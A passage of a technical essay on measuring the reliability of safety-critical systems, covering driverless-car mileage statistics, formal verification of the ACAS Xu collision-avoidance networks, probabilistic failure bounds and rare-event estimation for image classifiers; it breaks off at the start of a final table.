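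*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running continuously would take 114 years to produce a single failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

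They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to predict the final version's rate. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers worked through six bugs. By extrapolation, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 bugs, but the last of these would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The failure rate might also depart from the extrapolated curve, and testing couldn't reveal this in time.

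Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible failure rate is before testing, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the test results likely. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

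t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without failure. An observer can be more confident only by starting with a stronger prior. In one example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million before testing begins.

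That belief needs its own evidence. A company might cite its development method's record of success. If the method succeeded on all of n earlier products, and we had no other reason to trust it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

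### Using only the part of a prior that holds up

Engineers usually know something before the first test mile, though not enough to justify a full prior. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep a role in safety claims because certainty is rarely available. For such cases, they use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the expert states only a partial belief and the analyst fills in the rest of the prior in the way least favourable to the claim.

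Suppose design reviews and closed-course tests justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most half the human rate, but don't show how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed over higher rates. The claim to test is that the car is no worse than a human driver. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly half the human rate and the 10% just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

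Now the fleet drives 137 million miles without a death. A car at the human rate would manage this with a probability of 22%, and a car at half that rate with a probability of 47%. Weighting each by its prior gives

0.10 × 0.22 = 0.022 and 0.90 × 0.47 = 0.423.

The probability that the car is worse than a human driver is now 0.022/(0.022 + 0.423), or about 5%. The fleet has reached 95% confidence in half of the 275 million miles, though this confidence is Bayesian and depends on the prior. If a sceptical regulator has only 50% confidence in the engineers' claim, the same calculation requires 540 million miles. Prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but the reduction depends on a prior probability that the engineers have to defend. Prior evidence helps much less with a target of one failure in a billion hours, because a feasible test barely changes the prior.

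### What resets the count

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in the mailing list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini, who agrees with the RAND conclusion and states this assumption. But Waymo changes its software and hardware and expands to new cities.

A software update could in principle make the earlier miles worthless as evidence of the car's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that long operation without failure seems the only way to become confident in a fix. The risk is greater with a neural network, because retraining it to fix one problem can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

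Waymo nevertheless pools the miles of all its versions because, it says, smaller groups would give less certain results. That reason holds for deaths, since a version that drove 50 million miles in a quarter without one would still have an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. But a quarter's driving is enough to assess serious injuries. If a version had no such crash in 50 million miles, its upper bound would be 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo could therefore publish separate results for recent versions on everything except deaths.

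The pooled results give some reason to trust the updates. An early comparison, which used a somewhat different benchmark, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction over 271.3 million miles is 82%. If updates often made the cars much more dangerous, the reduction would probably have shrunk. However, a rare fault in the latest version might not show up in these averages.

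A new city changes D but not M. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta in its analysis for the first time in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. The difference is already clear for crashes causing any injury, since Waymo's cars had about 7 in Atlanta and human drivers would have had 55.

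Data from other cities help fill the gap. Across the five areas, Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varies between 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo's rate in a similar sixth city would probably not be very different. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) treats a move to a new city as an insurance pricing problem. Credibility weighting is an actuarial method that combines a group's own short record with a longer record from elsewhere, and gives the group's own record more weight as it grows. The method works only if the longer record is relevant, and data from five cities with almost no snow provide little information about crash rates during a Minneapolis winter.

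### Can simulation replace the miles?

Ten thousand simulated cars running at normal speed would cover 275 million miles in 46 days, and developers could repeat the test for every update. They can save even more by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of the car once in a million miles. A tester simulates 10,000 such encounters, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. The estimated rate of these collisions is

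(1/1,000,000) × (20/10,000) = 2 per billion miles.

Observing 20 such collisions on real roads would take about 10 billion miles. The method is a simple form of importance sampling. Multilevel splitting, a related technique, approaches the collision through a series of increasingly dangerous stages.

Waymo's researchers applied a similar idea to fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, reconstructing them in simulation with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo presents this as evidence that the technology could prevent deaths, before its cars have driven enough miles to measure the effect.

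The study cannot provide a death rate by itself, because it starts from crashes that human drivers had. A driverless car might also cause fatal crashes that a person would have avoided, for example by misreading an unusual object or stopping in a dangerous place. The total rate includes both kinds of crash, and reconstructing more human crashes would not measure the second kind.

Every such estimate also depends on the simulator. If real pedestrians step out three times as often as assumed, the estimated rate in the example is a third of the true rate. If the simulated camera shows pedestrians more clearly at dusk than a real one does, the error could be much larger. More runs reduce only the random error and make a wrong estimate look more precise. The estimate also omits any situation the designers never thought of, however dangerous.

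Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. Waymo has plenty of minor crashes to compare but too few fatal ones, and fatal crashes are where the simulator is most needed. Butler and Finelli argued that, for reliability models in general, accuracy at moderate failure rates gives little reason to expect accuracy at extremely low ones.

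## Aircraft collision avoidance networks: from yes-or-no proofs to probability bounds

Collision avoidance between aircraft is easier to specify than driving, because a few numbers describe an encounter and engineers can often state the right advice as a formula. So since 2017, researchers have used a set of small collision avoidance networks to test methods for proving properties of neural networks and, more recently, for proving how often a network fails.

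### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks as a possible replacement for the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the networks' total size as less than 3 megabytes.

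Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects a network based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 parameters. It returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

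Developers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would put the probability of failure in similar encounters below about 2 in a million. But a network also produces advice for all the inputs between the simulated ones, and a proof can cover those.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3, for example, covers the case where an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both aircraft are above a certain speed. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The input conditions and the score requirement are all simple inequalities.

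### Deciding a property case by case

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows how such a proof works. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

The network fails if y exceeds 0.75. Each unit is either on or off, so there are four cases to check, and in each case the network is a weighted sum. If both units are off, y is 0. If only one is on, y is at most 0.5. If both are on, y equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which exceeds 0.75 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.75. The inputs 0.9 and 0.9 give y = 0.8, so they are a counterexample. If failure instead meant that y exceeds 1, it would be impossible in all four cases, which would prove that the network never fails.

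With 300 units there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids checking most of them. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or to show that none exist. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, and at first allows values that don't match the ReLU function. Once it has values that satisfy the linear constraints, it repairs the mismatched pairs one by one. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same pair five times.

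It also tracks the range of each variable, which can make further splits unnecessary. In the small network, y can't exceed 0.5 once the first unit is off, so the state of the second doesn't matter. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others. The search ends when it either finds an input on which the network fails or reaches a contradiction in every case, which proves that no such input exists.

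Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applies. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found a counterexample to property 8, which says that one of the networks must either keep advising a weak left turn or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

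Proof time depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. Katz and colleagues tested whether the advice stays the same when every input changes by up to a given amount. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding such properties is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is a failing input, and checking it takes one run of the network. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also lead to fast solutions for many scheduling and logic problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

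Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate it:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. For a puzzle with n clauses, the sum of the results reaches n only if every clause is true, so determining whether the output can reach n amounts to solving the puzzle.

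The network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, because setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) gives the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and the property can require this distance to be zero. (The expression in *Reluplex* itself doesn't rule out one half, but this one repairs the argument.)

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and the ACAS Xu networks are evidently not among the hardest to verify. But it means that successfully verifying one network does not guarantee success on another of the same size.

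### What current verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers have compared their programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 questions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The questions still include the ACAS Xu properties, now with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

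The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which gives a quick but rough range for the output. If the range is too wide to decide the question, the program splits a unit into its on and off cases, where the lines fit exactly, and calculates the range again for each. This is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) skips many of the intermediate splits, which cuts the average time by 17% to 30% on image classifiers. Claude largely wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months.

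The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But only 18 questions are about it, and the easiest let only one pixel change. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as chat models, have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. They classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. The questions about them let each colour value change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

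A test outside the competition gives a better idea of how often proofs succeed. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The program left 5% of the questions undecided overall, and 14% for the worst network. That network classified 85% of the pictures correctly, but the program could prove for only 60% of the pictures that the answer was correct and would stay correct under small changes.

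In one chatbot benchmark, networks have to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The proofs cover only the classifier, although the language model is far larger and can also make mistakes.

### Rounding errors

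A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Consider a network that calculates

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier would correctly prove that y is at least 0.5. But with the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, the computer can't store a number that close above 16,777,216. It rounds the sum down, and y is 0 for every allowed input. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, so rounding mostly matters when the output is very close to the limit.

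Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that they were correct.

The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. If the resulting output meets the condition for failure only to within 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a program that proved the property.

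Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. To catch them, the competition includes networks with hidden failing inputs. It awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The seL4 proofs are less exposed to such bugs because a proof checker checked them.

### From a verdict to a rate

Suppose both inputs of the two-unit network are uniformly distributed, so that every point of the unit square is equally likely. The failure probability is then the area of the part of the square where the network fails:

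- If failure means that y exceeds 0.1, the probability is 64.5%.
- If it means that y exceeds 0.75, the failing inputs form a triangle with sides of 1/4 next to the right angle, so the probability is 1/32.
- If it means that y exceeds 0.999, the probability is 1 in 2 million.

The verdict is "unsafe" in all three cases. To tell them apart, a verifier has to measure the set of failing inputs. In 2023, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that this counting version of the problem is #P-complete. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does. It can also be much harder. If every clause in the logic puzzle has only two parts, deciding whether a solution exists is easy, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

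The puzzle network from above shows why failure probabilities are so hard to calculate. Suppose the property allows each input to be within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. Every solution of a puzzle with k variables then becomes a small cube of failing inputs with volume ε^k. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the failure probability is

p = (number of solutions) × ε^k,

so anyone who could calculate p exactly could also count the solutions. Monte Carlo sampling can still estimate p to within one percentage point, however complicated the network is. But with 50 variables and an ε of 0.01, a single solution takes up only 10^−100 of the input space. Sampling would never find it, and no known method can reliably distinguish such a probability from zero in a reasonable time. The hardness thus mainly concerns rare failures, which are also the ones that sampling misses.

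### Listing the safe regions approximately

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari and colleagues also proposed a way to map the safe part of the input space approximately. Their method divides the space into boxes and runs the network on random points in each. If every sampled point in a box is safe, the method lists the box as safe. If the results are mixed, it divides the box further, down to a minimum size.

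The guarantee comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. If more than 0.1% of a box were unsafe, the chance that 6,905 random points would all be safe would be less than 0.999^6905, or about 0.1%. With a thousand boxes, however, the method would be quite likely to wrongly pass at least one. To be 99.9% confident about all the boxes together, it needs about 13,800 points per box, only twice as many.

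Such a list shows where the network is safe. An aircraft could, for example, switch to a backup system whenever it left the listed regions. But up to 0.1% of the inputs in each box may still be unsafe, so the list can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

### Bounding a probability by dividing the inputs

A verifier can do the same without sampling. It again uses branch and bound, and tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it bounds the failure probability instead of returning a yes-or-no verdict. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a sound lower bound, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives a sound upper bound.

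In the two-unit network, the verifier starts with the whole square, where y ranges from 0 to 1. It can't prove this box safe or unsafe, so it halves each side to make four smaller boxes. In three of them at least one unit is off, so y is at most 0.5 and those boxes are safe. Only the top right quarter, where both inputs are above 0.5, remains undecided, so the failure probability is at most 1/4.

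The verifier divides this quarter into four boxes with sides of 1/4. In three of them y is at most 0.75, which is still allowed, so the undecided part shrinks to 1/16. The verifier then divides the remaining box into four and can prove a box unsafe for the first time, the one in the top right corner. (At its lower left corner y is exactly 0.75, but a single point has probability zero.) One of the other three new boxes is safe, and the remaining two contain both safe and unsafe inputs.

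| Side of the smallest boxes | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 15/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 to 1/16 |
| 1/8 | 61/64 | 1/64 | 2/64 | 1/64 to 3/64 |

The true value, 1/32, is in the middle of the last range. Another round would narrow the range to between 3/128 and 5/128, and from here on every round halves its width. If the inputs aren't uniformly distributed, the verifier adds up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their areas.

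### Bounds for ACAS Xu

Dividing every undecided box in the same way wastes computation on boxes that contain only a small part of the boundary. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random samples to choose the cuts. The program takes the most probable undecided box, runs the network on random points in it and keeps mainly those near the boundary. It then fits these points with a regression tree, a simple statistical model that divides the box with a series of straight cuts. A verifier from the CROWN family tries to prove each new box safe or unsafe, so the final bounds hold whichever points were sampled.

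They tested the program on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. The table gives the failure probabilities their results imply for five of the networks, along with running times on a graphics card.

| Network | At least | At most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% | 1.53% | 47 s |
| 5-3 | 0% | 2.66% | 81 s |
| 3-1 | 2.79% | 7.67% | 190 s |
| 2-2 | 0.84% | 7.59% | 241 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01% | 7.64% | 386 s |

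The ranges for all nine networks are 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. ProbStar, an earlier program, gave ranges 4.6 to 12 points wide and usually took longer, though it ran on ordinary processors. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, hadn't finished any of the networks after two hours. ProbStar's bounds are also sound, so a user can combine them with the newer program's. For network 1-6, using ProbStar's lower bound narrows the range to 0.28–1.53%.

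The lower bounds give a minimum failure rate, which a counterexample can't. Network 3-1 fails on at least 2.79% of these inputs, so its failures are common. The definition of a failure is less clear. Li and colleagues say they tested property 2, which they describe as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best option, but property 2 in *Reluplex* forbids it from being the worst. The percentages also apply only to the Gaussian inputs, and a failure rate per flight hour would require a distribution of real encounters.

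Sampling would give similar numbers much faster. By the rule of three, about 200 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1.5%, and 200 runs of such a small network take a fraction of a second. A million runs would be enough to estimate a failure probability of 1% to within about 2% of its value. The proved ranges are far wider than that, and too wide to establish the very low failure probabilities for which a proof would be most useful.

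More inputs make the ranges wider. Li and colleagues also tested networks that control a simulated rocket landing, with nine inputs and only 100 ReLU units, and got ranges 8 to 65 percentage points wide. Some of the difference is because the program stopped dividing boxes earlier than for ACAS Xu, at a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in 100,000.

### Splitting on units instead of inputs

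When a network has many inputs, splitting on the ReLU units, as Reluplex does, can work better. In the two-unit network, this gives the exact answer after two splits. Whenever a unit is off, y is at most 0.5. When both are on, the network fails where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.75, which is a triangle of area 1/32. Dividing the square into boxes never gives the exact answer, because some boxes always lie across the triangle's diagonal side.

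In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) apply this idea to larger networks. Their program splits a unit into two possible states, calculates linear bounds on the output for each, and uses them to bound the probability that the unit is in that state and the output is correct. They prove that for ReLU networks the method always finishes and gives the right answer if it can calculate these probabilities exactly.

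They asked whether a network meets its specification with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise disturbs the input. Because this is a yes-or-no question, they report how often the program finished within two minutes and give no widths. The table compares the better of their two versions with an earlier program by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that splits on the inputs.

| Network | Inputs | Finished, splitting on units | Finished, splitting on inputs |
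|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% | 92% |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 99.8% | 42% |
| Digit classifier, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 100% | 23% |
| Digit classifier, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 57% | 7% |
| Photo classifier (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 57% | 7% |

Splitting on the inputs works better than splitting on units for ACAS Xu, which has 300 units but only five inputs. Splitting on units is better for the other networks, though it succeeds less often as they grow.

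In practice, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, because each case involves several inequalities in hundreds of dimensions and exact calculation would take too long. Their certificates therefore hold with a stated confidence, usually above 99.99%, and are not strictly sound bounds. But if a statistical guarantee is good enough, sampling the network directly is much easier. If a network's success probability were below 95%, the chance of 180 successes in a row would be less than 1 in 10,000. For a network that almost always succeeds, 180 runs give the same assurance, whatever its size. Splitting on units would have a clear advantage only if there were a fast way to calculate the probabilities exactly.

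### When the input distribution is uncertain

All these bounds assume that the input distribution is known. For aircraft encounters, engineers may know roughly how often each speed and each distance occurs, but not how often each combination occurs.

In the two-unit network, suppose each input is uniformly distributed but may depend on the other:

| How the inputs are related | Failure probability |
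|---|---|
| Independent | 1/32 |
| Always equal | 1/8 |
| x₂ = 1 − x₁ | 0 |

In the worst case, the failure probability is close to 1/4. The network can fail only if x₁ is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time, and x₂ could be just large enough each time. We know the network and both inputs' distributions exactly, but without knowing how the inputs are related, we can prove only that the failure probability is between 0 and 1/4.

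*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents a way to calculate such bounds for larger networks. The user gives upper and lower limits for the distribution of each input and for how the inputs depend on each other. The method carries both sets of limits through the network layer by layer. Its final bounds hold for every distribution within the limits, which would prevent an unjustified assumption of independence from making a network look safer than it is.

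The method has not yet been implemented, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of units per layer. The bounds would also often be wide, as in the two-unit network, but in that case the width would correctly reflect how little the engineers know about the inputs.

### Dimension, size and the written property

The number of inputs limits any method that divides the input space into boxes. In the square, halving the range's width doubled the number of undecided boxes, because the boundary is a line. With d inputs the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of boxes by about 2^(d−1). Making the range ten times narrower takes about 10 times as many boxes for two inputs, 10,000 times as many for five, and 10^783 times as many for a picture with 784 pixels. Choosing the cuts carefully reduces these numbers, but Li and colleagues count dimension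 among their method's main weaknesses.

Proving low failure probabilities is infeasible for the same reason. To lower the upper bound for ACAS Xu network 1-6 from 1.53% to one in a billion, the undecided part would have to shrink by a factor of about 15 million. By this rule, with five inputs, that would take more than 10^28 times as many boxes. The calculation would be feasible only if the network were so clearly safe that the verifier could prove large boxes safe.

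Splitting on units avoids this problem, but the computation required can double with every unit whose state the verifier can't determine. A large language model has millions of units, and many of its operations are more complicated than ReLU.

Finally, the property itself can be badly specified, even for networks with only five inputs. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. A failure probability for this property would therefore have measured how often the networks do something harmless.

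Nobody has a formula for which pictures show a pedestrian, so verifiers of image classifiers usually start from a picture whose content is known and check whether the label stays the same when the picture changes slightly.

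## Image classifiers under random noise: statistical estimates of rare errors

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) asked how likely a classifier is to mislabel a picture after a small random change. Their example was a network that recognises objects in front of a driverless car. The manufacturer has to decide whether the network's mistakes are rare enough to put the car on the road.

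### How often noise changes the label

For example, a classifier might correctly label a picture of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Noise then changes every pixel independently by a random amount of up to 0.1. The input distribution D is the distribution of noisy copies of this one picture, and the failure probability p is the chance that a noisy copy gets a different label.

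The classifier calculates a number for each of the ten digits and chooses the digit with the highest number. Webb and colleagues subtract the number for the correct digit from the highest of the other nine. The difference is the copy's score, which is negative as long as the label is right. A copy fails when its score reaches zero, so a score of −1 is closer to failure than a score of −9.

Random noise seldom fools a classifier, even one that an attacker can fool easily. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) cites earlier research showing that for an image with d inputs, an attack needs only about 1/√d of the strength of random noise, or 1/28 for 784 pixels. An attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. The probability p that random noise causes an error is therefore often too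 small to measure by direct sampling.

### Multilevel splitting step by step

Direct sampling records only whether each copy failed. Multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, also uses the scores:

1. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the picture and calculate their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring tenth of the copies reach.
3. Discard the other 9,000 copies.
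4. Draw 10,000 copies at random from the 1,000 survivors, so that each survivor appears about ten times.
5. Change the pixels of every copy slightly at random. Keep the change if the noise stays within the allowed range and the score doesn't fall below the threshold, and otherwise undo it. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new copies, and stop once the threshold reaches zero.
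7. Multiply together the fractions of copies that reached each threshold.

The moves in step 5 form a Markov chain because each one depends only on the copy's current state. Without these moves, the population would soon consist of duplicates. After enough moves, the copies resemble fresh random draws from all the noisy pictures that reach the threshold.

Suppose the thresholds turn out to be −9, −7, −5, −3, −1 and 0, and a tenth of the copies reach each one. The failure probability is then 0.1^6, or one in a million. If 30% of the copies had reached the last threshold, the probability would be 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million. With 10,000 independent copies, each estimate of one tenth has a relative error of about 3%, and the six errors combine to about 7%.

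With these settings, every level after the first takes 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a probability of one in a million therefore takes about 50 million runs, half of what direct sampling needs for an error of 10%. The savings grow at lower probabilities. Estimating a probability of one in a trillion takes 12 levels and about 110 million runs, while direct sampling would need 100 trillion.

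If the network never fails, the threshold never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen limit and report a failure rate of zero. In one experiment the limit was about 3 × 10^−109.

### How well the estimates held up

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with direct sampling on four tasks. In one, a network predicted from six numbers whether two cars would collide. In the other three, networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

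| Task | Network | Direct samples per estimate | Time for direct sampling | Time for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | about 60 units | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 512 hidden units | 5 billion | 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 million parameters | 5 million | 1 hour | 5–15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for direct sampling. The chains needed more moves to give an accurate result on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits.

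The collision network is small enough for formal verifiers, which had shown that, of 500 properties, 172 can fail and 328 cannot. Splitting gave the right verdict on all 500. Direct sampling found no failures for eight of the 172, even with 10 billion samples each, so by the rule of three their failure probabilities are probably below 3 in 10 billion.

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier during training that makes robustness easier to prove. The training covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It also improved resistance to noise of up to 0.2, but after about 20 rounds, resistance to noise of up to 0.3 began to fall. The verifier could not check noise levels of 0.2 or 0.3 because it ran out of memory.

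However, these experiments do not confirm the very small estimates. For the collision network, direct sampling could accurately check probabilities only down to about 3 in 10 million. Below that, the main evidence is that repeated runs gave similar answers, but they would also agree if they all missed the same failures.

### Testing a threshold by direct sampling

A manufacturer may only need to know whether p is below some acceptable level. PROVERO, a program by Baluta and colleagues, answers this question with a stated confidence. It uses direct sampling but tries to stop early by starting with easier tests, such as whether p is far above the threshold, and testing closer to the threshold only if the result is unclear. If the threshold is 10% and the true value is 30%, about 4,200 samples are enough for 99% confidence. A standard method that first estimates p to within 0.05 percentage points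 would need 55 million.

In tests on 38 networks, PROVERO gave a verdict for more than 95% of the pictures and noise levels. The networks included five large photo classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, and ERAN, a formal verifier, ran out of time on all five. PROVERO also measured how strong the noise could get before more than about 0.1% of the noisy copies failed. Pictures that withstood stronger noise tended to withstand stronger deliberate attacks, with an average correlation of about 0.85. Random testing can therefore roughly indicate which pictures are easy to attack, though it doesn't rule out an attack on any of them.

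Lower thresholds require many more samples. Under PROVERO's formula, a single test needs about 64/θ samples to distinguish a failure probability of θ from one of 2θ with 99% confidence. That is 64,000 samples for a threshold of one in a thousand and 64 billion for one in a billion. At the 0.003 seconds per sample that Baluta and colleagues report for their large networks, the one-in-a-billion test would take about six years for one picture. Choosing easier tests does not avoid this, because a sample much smaller than 1/θ will probably contain no failures whether the failure probability is θ or 2θ.

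The number of samples also depends on how much the tester wants to learn. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a classifier recognises a noisy image of a 7 at least 99% of the time. One method estimates the whole distribution of the safety margin and needs 38,005 samples, while another uses only the worst sample and needs 1,251. The classifier failed the requirement under both methods.

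### Testing a threshold by splitting

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) replaces PROVERO's direct sampling with a form of splitting that can use as few as two noisy copies. With two copies, the program discards the lower-scoring one at each step and duplicates the other. It then moves the duplicate at random while keeping its score above that of the discarded copy. The test ends when both copies are failures or after a preset number of steps.

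Each step multiplies the remaining probability by a random factor whose geometric mean is 0.61. If p were 10^−10, reaching a failure would take 46 steps on average, and only 1% of runs would need 64 or more. So if 64 steps produce no failure, the tester can reject a p of 10^−10 or higher with 99% confidence. The rule of three uses the same reasoning but counts samples instead of steps.

With 40 moves per step, the test takes at most about 2,600 runs of the network. A threshold of 10^−30 takes 167 steps, or about 6,700 runs. The number of runs grows with the number of zeros in the threshold, whereas PROVERO's grows with 1/θ. Tit and colleagues estimate that their test needs about a ten-thousandth of the computation of Webb and colleagues' method, which used around a thousand copies and a thousand moves per level.

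Part of that saving comes from the task being easier, since two copies can find a failure but are far too few to measure p accurately. When the program finds a failure, it reports an estimate of p that halves with every step. For a true p of 10^−10, a typical run of 46 steps would give 2^−46, about 7,000 times too low. The estimates are correct on average only because a few runs give much higher values.

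Tit and colleagues compared their test, using a probability threshold of 10^−35, with a fast verifier on four MNIST classifiers. The verifier can prove robustness but often leaves an image undecided.

| Largest change per pixel | Pictures proved robust | Pictures that passed the splitting test |
|---|---|---|
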